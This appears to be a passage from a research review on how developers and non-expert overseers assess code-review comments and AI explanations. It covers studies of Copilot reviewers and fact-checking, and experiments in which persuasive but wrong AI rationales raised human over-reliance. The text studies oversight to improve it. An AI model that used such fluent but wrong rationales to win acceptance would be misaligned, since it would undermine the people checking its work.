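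| Type of comment | Rating from definition | Rating from examples | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional defect (missing or wrong behaviour) | 4.50 | 4.26 | 0.5% |
| Validation (failure to catch invalid input) | 3.81 | 4.50 | 3.7% |
| Logical error | 4.51 | 3.71 | 2.3% |
| Question | 4.08 | 3.89 | 13.6% |
| Documentation | 3.83 | 3.63 | 33.3% |
| Praise | 2.99 | 3.07 | 4.2% |
| Layout | 3.12 | 2.71 | 3.9% |

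As at Microsoft, developers cared most about faults in what the program does, though fewer than a fifth of comments were about them. The name of a fault didn't reliably predict how useful developers would find a comment about it. Logical errors ranked first when developers judged fault types by their definitions but tenth when they judged them by examples, while validation rose from eighth to first. Each type had only two examples, so the choice of examples may explain much of the difference.

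Turzo and Bosu also asked developers to describe in their own words what makes a review useful. About 44% of the 160 respondents mentioned finding defects, and 28% mentioned appropriate language, which included being respectful and constructive. Thirteen respondents mentioned concrete examples, and twelve mentioned being understandable.

These grades can't show whether developers could tell right comments from wrong ones. Turzo and Bosu left false alarms out of the survey because they considered them useless, so the developers graded only kinds of comment the researchers thought were valid.

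Turzo and Bosu did not replicate some of the Microsoft results in this project. They found no significant link between usefulness and either the reviewer's experience with the file or the number of files in the change. Their statistical model explained very little of the variation in usefulness, so they could have missed modest effects. Rahman and colleagues had found only a small difference in experience. The reviewer had reviewed the file before for 87% of useful comments and 85% of the others. The large gap at Microsoft may therefore depend on how the company works, or on how its researchers measured usefulness.

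### How reviewers explain their comments

For *Explaining Explanations* (2024), Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues read 793 comments from five of Google's open-source projects, including Android and Chromium, to study the reasons reviewers give. In 42% of the comments, the reviewer suggested a change without giving a reason. Another 38% contained both a suggestion and an explanation, 10% only an explanation, and the rest neither.

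The researchers then sorted 298 of the explained comments into seven types. The last column of the table below is an inference from their definitions, not a finding of the study.

| How the reviewer explains the comment | Share | What a reader would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| States a problem with the code | 40% | Whether the code has this problem |
| Gives a benefit of the suggested change | 25% | Whether the change would bring this benefit |
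| Cites a rule or principle | 10% | Whether the rule exists and applies here |
| Expresses a preference or opinion | 9% | Whether the preference is a good enough reason |
| Points to similar code | 13%, combined with test scenarios | Whether the two cases are really alike |
| Describes a test scenario | 13%, combined with similar code | Whether the code fails in that scenario |
| Describes a future consequence | 3% | Whether the prediction is plausible |

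About two-thirds of the explanations state a problem or a benefit, and the reader usually has to understand the code to confirm it. Fewer than a quarter give the reader something more specific to look up or try, such as a rule, a similar piece of code or a test scenario, which is the closest to a counterexample.

In one Chromium discussion, a reviewer asked the programmer to declare a variable so that the programming language would "know about it". When the programmer asked why, the reviewer replied that the project's rule was always to declare such variables, and the programmer made the change. Widyasari and colleagues use this case to show that a different explanation can get a different response. The second explanation may have been easier to check, since a rule is often easy to look up. But the programmer may also have complied because the rule had authority, without considering whether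 it made sense here.

Widyasari and colleagues' study can't show which type of explanation works best because it had no unsuccessful comments for comparison. The researchers had already used a version of Microsoft's decision tree to remove comments that did not seem useful.

### What Google learned from automated warnings

Reviewers who word their comments differently usually also raise different faults, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the wording. With an automated tool, engineers can change the message without changing the fault it detects.

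*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a May 2009 review in which hundreds of Google engineers examined 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a static analysis tool that looks for likely faults in code without running it. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were correct, but a significant fraction of the bugs were not important enough to fix.

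Google later built Tricorder, a system that shows automated warnings as comments during code review. In *Tricorder* (2015), Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues use the term "effective false positive" for any warning that a developer chooses not to act on, and they limit these to fewer than 10% of the warnings shown in review. By this definition, a correct warning counts as a false positive if the developer doesn't understand it and does nothing, but a mistaken warning doesn't count if it leads the developer to make the code more readable.

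Developers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and reviewers can click "Please fix". The Tricorder team disables an analyser, a program that produces warnings, if its ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks goes above 10%. In January 2018, developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, a ratio of about 5%. However, a developer who ignores a warning without clicking adds to neither count.

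One analyser warned programmers when they gave a text-formatting function too many values. About once a week, somebody complained that the warning was wrong because their code had as many placeholders as values. The warning was right every time, because the function recognised only the placeholder `%s` and the programmers had used others. The team added this explanation to the message, and the complaints stopped. Sadowski and colleagues report that 75% of the bugs filed against one analyser came from misunderstandings of its wording. Its developers fixed these by rewriting the message or linking to more documentation.

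This is better evidence about format than the correlations in human comments, because the tool detected the same fault before and after the change. Programmers who read the old message counted their placeholders and seemed to have proof that the message was wrong. The new message gave them the fact they were missing, which they could look up. There was no comparison group, though, and the end of the complaints doesn't show how many programmers checked the new message and how many simply believed it.

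### What "triggered a change" measures

*Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2025) reports that most research on useful review comments has followed Microsoft's finding that useful comments trigger changes. Judging comments by whether they trigger changes is easy and fairly objective, and it matched the opinions of Microsoft's programmers reasonably well. But this measure combines several things that matter separately to an overseer.

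A change doesn't prove that the comment was correct. A programmer who gets the false alarm about "/safedir/../secret", a path that the example function already refuses, might add a line rejecting every path that contains ".." instead of arguing, and the comment would then count as useful. The programmer might also change a nearby line for an unrelated reason. A correct comment about symlinks might lead to a change in another file and count as not useful under Rahman and colleagues' rule.

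The measure doesn't account for importance either, since correcting a typo counts as much as closing a security hole. It also favours faults that are easy to fix. If a comment reveals that the whole design is wrong, the programmer may agree and still put off the work. Turzo and Bosu count a comment as useful if the programmer explicitly defers the fix. This is one reason their figure of about 77% useful comments isn't comparable with the 65.5% at Microsoft or the 55.5% in Rahman and colleagues' data.

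Programmers may also make changes because of social pressure. Google's reviewers usually withhold approval until the programmer has addressed every comment, whether it came from a person or a tool. Sadowski and colleagues consider it an advantage that reviewers can tell when a programmer has ignored a warning. In a survey of 911 Microsoft developers, 34% said they worried about being judged and 31% said personal relationships affected their code reviews (Greiler, Bird and colleagues, 2016, *Appendix to Code Reviewing in the Trenches*). A programmer who wants approval by the end of the day may find it easier to make a harmless change than to prove a senior colleague wrong.

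This is a serious problem for comparing formats, because a format that led programmers to accept more wrong comments would also raise the share of comments that triggered a change. The records don't include which comments were right, so we can't tell from them whether a format made comments faster to check or only made programmers quicker to accept them.

### Readers who did not write the code

Programmers can understand very short comments on their own code. In one of Widyasari and colleagues' examples, the reviewer's whole comment on the word "EXPECT" was "ASSERT", meaning that the programmer should replace "EXPECT" with "ASSERT". A non-expert overseer wouldn't know what was wrong with "EXPECT" or whether it mattered. So the large share of useful comments without explanations doesn't mean that overseers can do without explanations.

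The programmer's silence is also easier to interpret than an overseer's. At Microsoft, 88% of comments were useful when the programmer did not reply, compared with 49% when they did. Bosu and colleagues found that silence very often meant the programmer accepted the point. A non-expert overseer who accepts a comment without asking anything may have understood it or may have deferred to the critic.

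None of these studies timed how long it took to understand a comment. *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2023) reviews seven studies of usefulness and lists evaluation measures that include precision, recall and accuracy but not time. There are only rough indications of the time needed. The Microsoft developers rated, explained and categorised about one comment a minute on their own recent code. Widyasari and colleagues estimate that experienced programmers took about ten minutes to assess each comment that an AI model had rewritten, on code that was not their own. That included judging whether the explanation was correct and looking up any rules it mentioned. The tasks were too different to attribute the whole gap to familiarity with the code, but they suggest that the time developers need for comments on their own code is a poor estimate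 of the time an outsider needs.

Google's experience with wording is the finding most likely to apply to non-experts. If professional programmers can misread a correct warning about code they have just written, people who know less are unlikely to do better. A critic can reduce the risk of misreading by stating the fact the complaint depends on, such as which placeholders a function accepts. Naming the relevant code may also help, but only if the overseer can find and understand it.

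The Microsoft results on experience suggest a risk for overseers as well as reviewers. The first-time reviewers were professional programmers, but they still seem to have raised false issues because they didn't know the design. An overseer who is new to the code lacks the same background, and so might accept a false alarm when judging someone else's comment.

The OpenDev survey comes closest to testing outsiders, because its respondents saw screenshots of comments and code and had to imagine being the author. However, 79% of them had more than five years' experience in software development, and Turzo and Bosu deliberately chose comments that clearly stated what needed to change, which overseers can't count on a critic to do.

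## How developers respond to review comments written by AI

AI reviewers post many comments on public code, and the same tool may include replacement code in one comment and only prose in the next. Researchers can therefore compare formats across tens of thousands of comments. As with human reviews, though, a developer's acceptance of a comment doesn't prove it was right.

### Comments with and without a suggested fix

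In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments that three AI coding tools (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex) had left on pull requests in 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked its discussion as resolved or replied that they had dealt with it, so it is safer to call these comments "accepted" than "useful".

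Developers accepted 75.5% of the comments that came with a suggested fix and 64.6% of those that didn't. Cynthia and colleagues also express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are the number of accepted comments divided by the number not accepted:

```
odds with a fix:     22,463 / 7,295 = 3.08
odds without a fix:  15,117 / 8,289 = 1.82
odds ratio:          3.08 / 1.82    = 1.69
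```

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that fixes made no difference. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each feature of a comment relates to acceptance while holding the other measured features constant, and the ratio fell to 1.62. If a comment has a 64.6% chance of acceptance without a fix, an odds ratio of 1.62 raises the chance to about 75%, so the ratio doesn't mean that developers accepted 62% more comments.

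Developers were slightly less likely to accept longer comments, with an odds ratio of 0.93 for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the length. Assuming a natural logarithm, doubling the length of a comment with a 70% chance of acceptance would lower that chance to about 69%. Length mattered more for comments about faults in what the program does (odds ratio 0.86) and made practically no difference for comments about structure, naming and documentation.

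The odds ratio for comments that contained any explanation was 0.59, but this probably reflects the kind of fault that needs no explanation rather than a disadvantage of explaining. Almost every comment contained an explanation. The 653 that did not were mostly about surface matters such as documentation, layout and naming, which are easy to understand and fix. Just 16 concerned functional faults. When the researchers analysed functional faults separately, they found no significant penalty for explaining.

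The type of explanation made a small difference. Developers were slightly more likely to accept comments that cited a rule, a benefit or an example (odds ratios of 1.08 to 1.14), and tended to be less likely to accept those that described a scenario in which the code might fail. This is surprising if acceptance measures how easy a comment is to check, since a scenario resembles a counterexample, which should be easy to check. But scenarios probably accompany functional complaints, which developers accepted less often (67% against 74% for the rest). A developer who can try a scenario may also find out sooner that the comment is wrong.

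None of these features predicts acceptance well. The model's AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, was 0.58. Given a random accepted comment and a random unaccepted one, the model would score the accepted one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model leaves out most of what determines a developer's response, including whether the comment was correct.

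The results also mainly describe Copilot, which wrote more than four-fifths of the comments. Developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. When the researchers analysed each tool separately, the same features predicted little for Cursor and Codex, and there was too little data to fit those models properly. So the study provides good evidence that developers accept Copilot's comments more often when they include fixes, but little evidence about the other tools.

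### Why developers rejected comments

Developers left 15,652 comments unresolved and replied to only 1,056 of them. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the resulting discussions and sorted them by the developer's response. They also split developers into core (the most active fifth in each project, by pull requests written and reviewed) and peripheral (the rest). The percentages below are shares of each group's discussions, calculated from the study's counts.

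| Developer's response | All | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but didn't mark it as resolved | 114 | 54 (19%) | 60 (32%) |
| Said the code was deliberate | 112 | 81 (29%) | 31 (17%) |
| Said the comment was wrong | 67 | 32 (11%) | 35 (19%) |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 | 25 (9%) | 14 (8%) |
| Wanted more discussion | 36 | 20 (7%) | 16 (9%) |
| Something else, such as postponing the work | 102 | 72 (25%) | 30 (16%) |

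Developers most often rejected a comment because they had written the code that way on purpose. For example, when the AI tool proposed a different approach to logging, one developer explained that the logs were already going where they were meant to go. Core developers gave this kind of reason more often, presumably because they know more about the reasons for the project's design. Of the resolved Copilot comments for which the researchers could classify the developer, core developers resolved 78%. That doesn't show that they accept comments more readily, since they may have received more of them.

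In 12 discussions, the code already handled the alleged problem. One developer replied, "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case." Someone who read only the commented line would have missed the check.

These rejections are discouraging for non-expert overseers, who can't tell that the code was deliberate. They can't learn this from replacement code either. To help them, a critic would have to state its assumptions about what the developers intended, so that the overseer could ask someone who knows.

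### Where a comment sits and how much code it contains

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), Sun, Kuang and colleagues compared four AI review tools on GitHub. Two of the tools attached each comment to a small block of changed code, and the other two reviewed a whole file at a time. The researchers used AI models to judge whether later code changes at least partly addressed each comment. The models' judgments matched human labels about 92% of the time on a set of 150 comments.

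Developers acted on 19.2% and 6.5% of the comments from the two block-level tools, but only 4.2% and 0.9% of those from the whole-file tools. They acted on 60% of human comments in the same projects. Placement plausibly affects whether developers act on a comment, since with a whole-file comment they have to work out which lines each suggestion is about.

But the tools also differed in their instructions and AI models. The best block-level tool gave its model more than 400 words of instructions, including a warning against generalities. The most popular whole-file tool gave a short, generic request, and 40% of its comments contained no specific suggestion. It also relied mostly on GPT-3.5, while the block-level tools used GPT-4, a stronger model. Among specific comments written by GPT-4 models, developers acted on 16.4% of those from that whole-file tool and 7.1% of those from the weaker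 of the two block-level tools. Block-level comments therefore don't always get a better response, and some of their apparent benefit comes from better models and instructions.

The amount of code in a comment was more clearly related to whether developers acted on it. Among specific AI comments, developers acted on 4.2% of those with no code and 23.2% of those that were more than half code. For human comments, the share rose from 71% to 90%. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers can easily follow code-heavy comments by copying and pasting. That would explain why developers act on these comments more often, but it isn't evidence that they check them.

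Sun and colleagues also recommend concise comments, though their evidence for this is weaker. The correlation between a comment's length and its effect on their model's predictions was −0.24, smaller in magnitude than the 0.3 they generally treat as meaningful. Length was not among the ten most important features when they analysed AI comments alone.

Developers with up to 124 earlier contributions to a project acted on 16.1% of specific AI comments, compared with 3.3% for the most experienced group. Less experienced developers may make more mistakes that an AI tool can find, or they may be worse at recognising when the tool is wrong. The records don't show how much each explanation contributes.

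The subject of a comment also affects how developers respond. In *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 4,000 comments by an AI reviewer at the software company Atlassian. They counted a comment as resolved if a later version changed the exact line it was attached to. By this measure, developers resolved 43.3% of comments on readability, 41.9% on bugs, 36.2% on maintainability and 28.6% on design. Goldman and colleagues note that design problems need broader changes and a deeper understanding of the code. The resolution measure also misses fixes made elsewhere in the code. The AI model that sorted the comments by type agreed only moderately with human labels.

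### OpenAI's figures and the problem of comparing rates

OpenAI runs its AI reviewer on every internal pull request. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, although the people who react may not be typical readers.

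Developers often made the changes requested in review comments with help from Codex. A developer can pass a comment to Codex and accept whatever code comes back, so a change doesn't show that a person assessed the complaint. Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer cases where merged code needed bug fixes. This is closer to evidence that the comments were right, but they give no numbers. They call over-reliance "a serious risk" and describe the AI reviewer as a support tool that cannot replace careful judgment.

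The acceptance rates in these studies range from about 1% to 71%, partly because each study counts something different:

| Study | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marks the discussion as resolved or says they have dealt with it | 71% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes code in response | 53% |
| Goldman and colleagues | A later version changes the exact line | 29–43%, depending on the type of comment |
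| Sun and colleagues | Later changes do at least part of what the comment asked | 1–19%, depending on the tool |

The tools also differed in quality and age, so the table can't show which reviewer is best. Comparisons within a single study are more informative because they use the same measure.

### What developers say about reading AI comments

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590. Many of the questions were about AI comments on pull requests that the respondents were reviewing for someone else. Though still professionals, these respondents were closer to overseers than to programmers reading comments on their own code.

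Between 963 and 1,214 people answered each question about problems with AI review. The figures below show how many of them ran into each problem at least about half the time.

| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| AI comments missed important issues | 54% |
| AI comments were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| Respondents worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| AI comments were inaccurate | 35% |
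| AI feedback was hard or slow to verify | 28% |

Developers who often found comments too wordy or complex outnumbered those who often found them hard to verify by almost two to one. This suggests that for many of these developers, reading the comments may be more of a burden than testing the claims in them.

In the survey, 89% of respondents said they check whether AI comments are valid or relevant, but the question didn't cover how often or how carefully they check. 46% often worried about their own reviews, which suggests that some of this checking is less thorough than people would like.

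Developers seem to care more about whether review comments are right and complete than about how they are presented, so shortening comments may not be the most valuable improvement. Of the respondents, 26% had told their AI reviewer to change the length, tone or format of its comments, or had seen others do so. Newman and colleagues estimated how likely each strategy was to rank first, based on which ones people chose as most helpful. The estimate was 1% for changing length, tone or format and 20% for running several passes or several AI reviewers on the same code.

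One developer interviewed had set up a tool to show comments one at a time and ask whether to approve, reject, skip or discuss each one, explaining, "I cannot tolerate having to scroll back through 15 different things". The same developer sometimes opened the code where a comment was anchored and reached an independent conclusion before deciding. This is a sensible way to check the code without being swayed by the comment, though nobody measured whether it led to fewer mistakes. Another interviewee complained that AI tools' comments on entire files made review impossible, which fits Sun and colleagues' results on whole-file tools.

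A third described comments that look as if they might make sense but don't. People change the code to follow them and introduce new problems.

### How reviewers check code they trust less

People also check work differently when they distrust its source. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 reviewers matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. The AI wrote code, not critiques, but the answers suggest what kind of evidence reviewers want when they trust the source less.

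When the code contained complicated logic, 65.0% of reviewers said they would run or inspect tests if AI had written it, compared with 52.1% if a person had. The share who said they would partly rewrite the logic to check it was also higher for AI-written code, at 20.5% compared with 11.1%. Reviewers also ranked eight activities by time spent, with 1 as the most. For AI-written code, running the code themselves rose from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, and working out the intent from the description fell from 2.98 to 4.01.

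Tests satisfied fewer reviewers when the code was written by AI. For human-written code, 41.0% said that tests covering the risky behaviour most often satisfied them, compared with 23.8% for AI-written code. The share who relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. Some respondents explained that AI-written tests can be shallow or miss the risky behaviour. Reviewers might also distrust a failing test from an AI critic, and a non-expert may be unable to reason through the critical cases instead.

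Reviewers reported all of this themselves, and they may check less when they are busy. In an experiment also summarised in the survey, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. Labelling the code as AI-written or human-written made no detectable difference to their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

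### Two readings of the suggested-fix result

Developers may be more likely to accept comments that include suggested fixes because the fixes make the comments easier to check. A comment like "This path check is unsafe" could mean several things, but replacement code shows the specific change the critic is proposing. The developer can compare the old and new lines, apply the fix and run the project's tests.

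One of Sun and colleagues' examples supports this reading. While reviewing a test for code that thins out a dataset, an AI tool proposed checking that the first and last timestamps stayed exactly the same. An experienced developer objected that rounding would make this check fail. The tool then proposed a version that allowed a small difference, and the developer adopted it. Because the tool wrote its proposal as code, the developer could say precisely what was wrong with it, whereas a vague request to "check the date range" would have hidden the mistake.

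The other reading is that a suggested fix is easy to accept but no easier to check. A developer can apply it directly on GitHub, but has to find a reason to reject it properly. Finished code can also look more authoritative than a paragraph. Singh and colleagues found that developers do accept wrong revisions, especially in complex code, and Sun and colleagues' remark about copying and pasting describes developers accepting code with very little effort. This would be more worrying for non-experts, who may be able to apply a fix but not judge it.

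Part of the effect may come from neither checking nor deference. A comment that includes a fix is more attractive even to a developer who already agrees with it, because it saves them from writing the change. AI tools may also attach fixes mainly to small, clear faults. Human reviewers suggest fixes mostly for minor work. *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025) found that 49% of the suggestions in its sample were general improvements, 26% were documentation and 17% were style, which leaves about 8% for fixing defects.

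In Cynthia and colleagues' data, too, comments with fixes were more likely to concern structure, naming, documentation and the like (about 68%, compared with 42% of those without). This imbalance can't explain the whole result, because developers also accepted comments about functional faults more often when they included a fix (74.4% against 61.3%). But the functional faults with suggested fixes may still have been simpler than those without.

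Acceptance rates can't settle the question, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI reviewer writes 100 comments, 80 right and 20 wrong, and adding fixes to the comments raises the number accepted from 65 to 76, roughly as in the real data.

| | Right comments accepted | Wrong comments accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fixes | 57 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 65 | 69 |
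| With fixes, if they help people check | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 | 88 |
| With fixes, if they encourage deference | 60 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 | 64 |

The last column adds the right comments accepted to the wrong comments rejected.

To test whether fixes help developers check comments or lead them to defer, researchers could take comments already known to be right or wrong and randomly assign people to see each one with or without its fix. Random assignment would keep the results from being skewed by tools attaching fixes to easier faults. If fixes raised acceptance of wrong comments as well as right ones, deference would be the better explanation. Participants should judge the comments without having to change any code, since otherwise they might accept a comment because its fix saves them work. Recording how long they took and whether they ran any code would help explain the result.

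The experiment would also have to score the complaint and the fix separately. A company with an AI reviewer could run a similar experiment on real pull requests by withholding the suggested fix from a random share of comments and testing afterwards whether each fault was gone.

Checking whether the commented line has changed is an unreliable way to tell whether a developer has fixed the fault. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) simulated the histories of small Python programs and found that this kind of check wrongly treated the fault as resolved in 72.9% of the versions that still contained it. Tests written from the review comments alone reduced that error rate to 13%. Such tests would be a practical way to measure whether accepted fixes work, provided that someone also checked whether the original complaints were right.

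## Experiments on explanations: easier checking or more deference

In a laboratory experiment, the researchers know the right answers in advance, whereas code-review records don't show which comments were right. Most of these experiments test an AI system's explanations of its own answers rather than critiques of someone else's work, but participants face a similar decision. They read some support for a claim and then accept or reject it.

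### The standard design

Researchers usually compare three groups. One answers questions alone, another also sees an AI's answers, and a third sees the answers with explanations. The researchers score each group's accuracy separately on the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong.

Average accuracy can rise even as over-reliance gets worse. In an invented example, an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly.

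| What people see | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |
| AI's answer | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| AI's answer and explanation | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 |

The explanation raises the number of correct answers by four, but people accept 14 of the AI's 20 wrong answers instead of 10, so over-reliance rises from 50% to 70%. The explanation raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions the AI got right and lowers it by 20 points on the others, so it improves the average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the AI were right half the time, people would get 60 questions right with the explanation, 65 with the bare answer and 70 alone.

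Even the 78 in the bottom row is lower than the 80 that anyone would score by simply copying the AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that people with AI help also did worse than the AI alone in eight earlier studies that had seemed to favour explanations. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's pooled analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

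### Explanations that raised acceptance of right and wrong answers

For a fairer test, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each version of each task ended up with about 100 participants.

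Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the AI or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. For the LSAT, it was an argument of at most two sentences, adapted from a preparation book. Participants earned more for correct answers and a bonus for high overall scores, and on the reviews they could not earn that bonus just by copying the AI.

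On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. Adding the highlights made no statistically significant difference, and neither did explanations on the other two tasks.

This lack of change hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, because it made them more willing to accept the answer either way. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided and learned to rely on the AI less.

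Replacing the AI's highlighted words with better explanations, phrases chosen by a researcher, made no significant difference to accuracy on the reviews.

### Mazes in which explanations reduced over-reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* tested whether people skip checks when checking takes too much effort. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could catch the mistake.

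Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the payment for a correct answer. The estimates below are in the units of their statistical model, not percentage points. A positive number means less over-reliance, and an interval that includes zero means the difference could be due to chance.

| Comparison | Participants | Reduction in over-reliance (95% interval) |
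|---|---|---|
| Drawn route or no explanation, 10 × 10 maze | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Drawn route or no explanation, 25 × 25 maze | the same 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Drawn route or no explanation, 50 × 50 maze | 170 others | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Drawn route or written directions, 25 × 25 maze | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Drawn route or written directions, 50 × 50 maze | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
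| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per maze, 50 × 50 maze | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The drawn route clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest maze, where finding the exit without help takes the most work. In the smallest maze, people could find the exit themselves about as easily as they could check the route.

The written directions are the closest thing here to a step-by-step explanation in prose. They listed every move ("left, left, up, right, down") and gave the same information as the drawn route. Yet people who read them relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who saw no explanation. To check the list, they had to find their place in the maze after every word. An explanation can be complete and accurate about each step and still take too much work to use.

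In a small follow-up, one group saw the line turn blue after it crossed a wall. Their over-reliance was 0%, but there were only 15 of them, and each saw about three wrong suggestions. Another 16 people saw the line stop at the wall, which was not clearly better than drawing the whole route. To turn the line blue, the researchers' program needed the location of the AI's mistake. An AI with that information would presumably have chosen another route. But a separate program could look for crossed walls without being able to solve the maze.

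### Why the two results are compatible

Bansal and colleagues' participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review. Highlighting a few words saves little of that time, and checking whether those words are representative means reading the rest. But in the largest maze, following a drawn route is much quicker than searching for a way out. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. The drawn route helped in large mazes but made no detectable difference in small ones, which is consistent with the earlier disappointing results.

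The effort of checking an explanation can account for its failure to help, but not for people doing worse with it than without it. Written directions, which were hard to check, left over-reliance roughly unchanged, but the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task seem to have increased it. This is probably because a short argument for the wrong answer can persuade people, unlike a list of turns. A critique written as a paragraph is more like the argument than the list.

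### Checking facts with explanations or with sources

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared an AI's explanation with the material a person would need to check it. The researchers paid 80 online workers, divided into five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Each worker judged 20 claims that other people had written to be deceptive, half of which were false.

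One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, as if from a search engine. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those passages, and a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The last group saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

People were about as accurate overall with the passages (73%) as with the explanation (74%), compared with 59% when they saw only the claims, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.0 minute with the explanation. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table splits the claims by whether that verdict was right, even for groups that never saw it.

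| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help and worse than chance. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so the wrong ones don't seem to have made them suspicious. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT.

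However, the explanations also helped people tell ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones to some extent, though the passages helped more. Because each claim was either true or false, we can work out how often people agreed with ChatGPT. People who read its explanations agreed with 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a gap of 22 points. People who saw only the claims happened to agree with 61% of the right verdicts and 51% of the wrong ones, a gap of 10 points. For people who read the passages, the figures were 79% and 46%, a gap of 33 points. With 16 people in each group, these gaps are only rough estimates.

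Among people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation, self-contradictions accounted for 41% of the cases in which they overruled a wrong one. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but then explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader noticed that the explanation supported the claim. Readers could not have caught a consistent mistake this way, and the ChatGPT of 2023 probably contradicted itself more often than current models do.

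Arguing both sides reduced over-reliance, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but it lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when the single explanation was right. Combining the two figures gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, compared with 74% for a single explanation.

ChatGPT could argue convincingly for something false. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won, it wrote one explanation in favour, which repeated the ranking, and one against, which correctly ranked him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, so a reader who didn't follow baseball could not tell which was right. In 42% of cases, readers given explanations for and against a claim chose the one that seemed stronger. They were judging the arguments, and that judgment depends on the quality of the evidence only if readers can see the evidence.

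### Narratives and missed overrides

Many newer experiments find that fluent prose from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, makes people more likely to accept advice without making them better at judging it.

The clearest warning comes from *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In this field experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 real proposals from a health innovation competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were not. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and the rest saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

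Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding a rationale increased compliance further but led to no better decisions than the recommendation alone. The evaluators responded to how persuasive the rationale was and whether it was consistent across the judging criteria, neither of which shows that a rationale is right.

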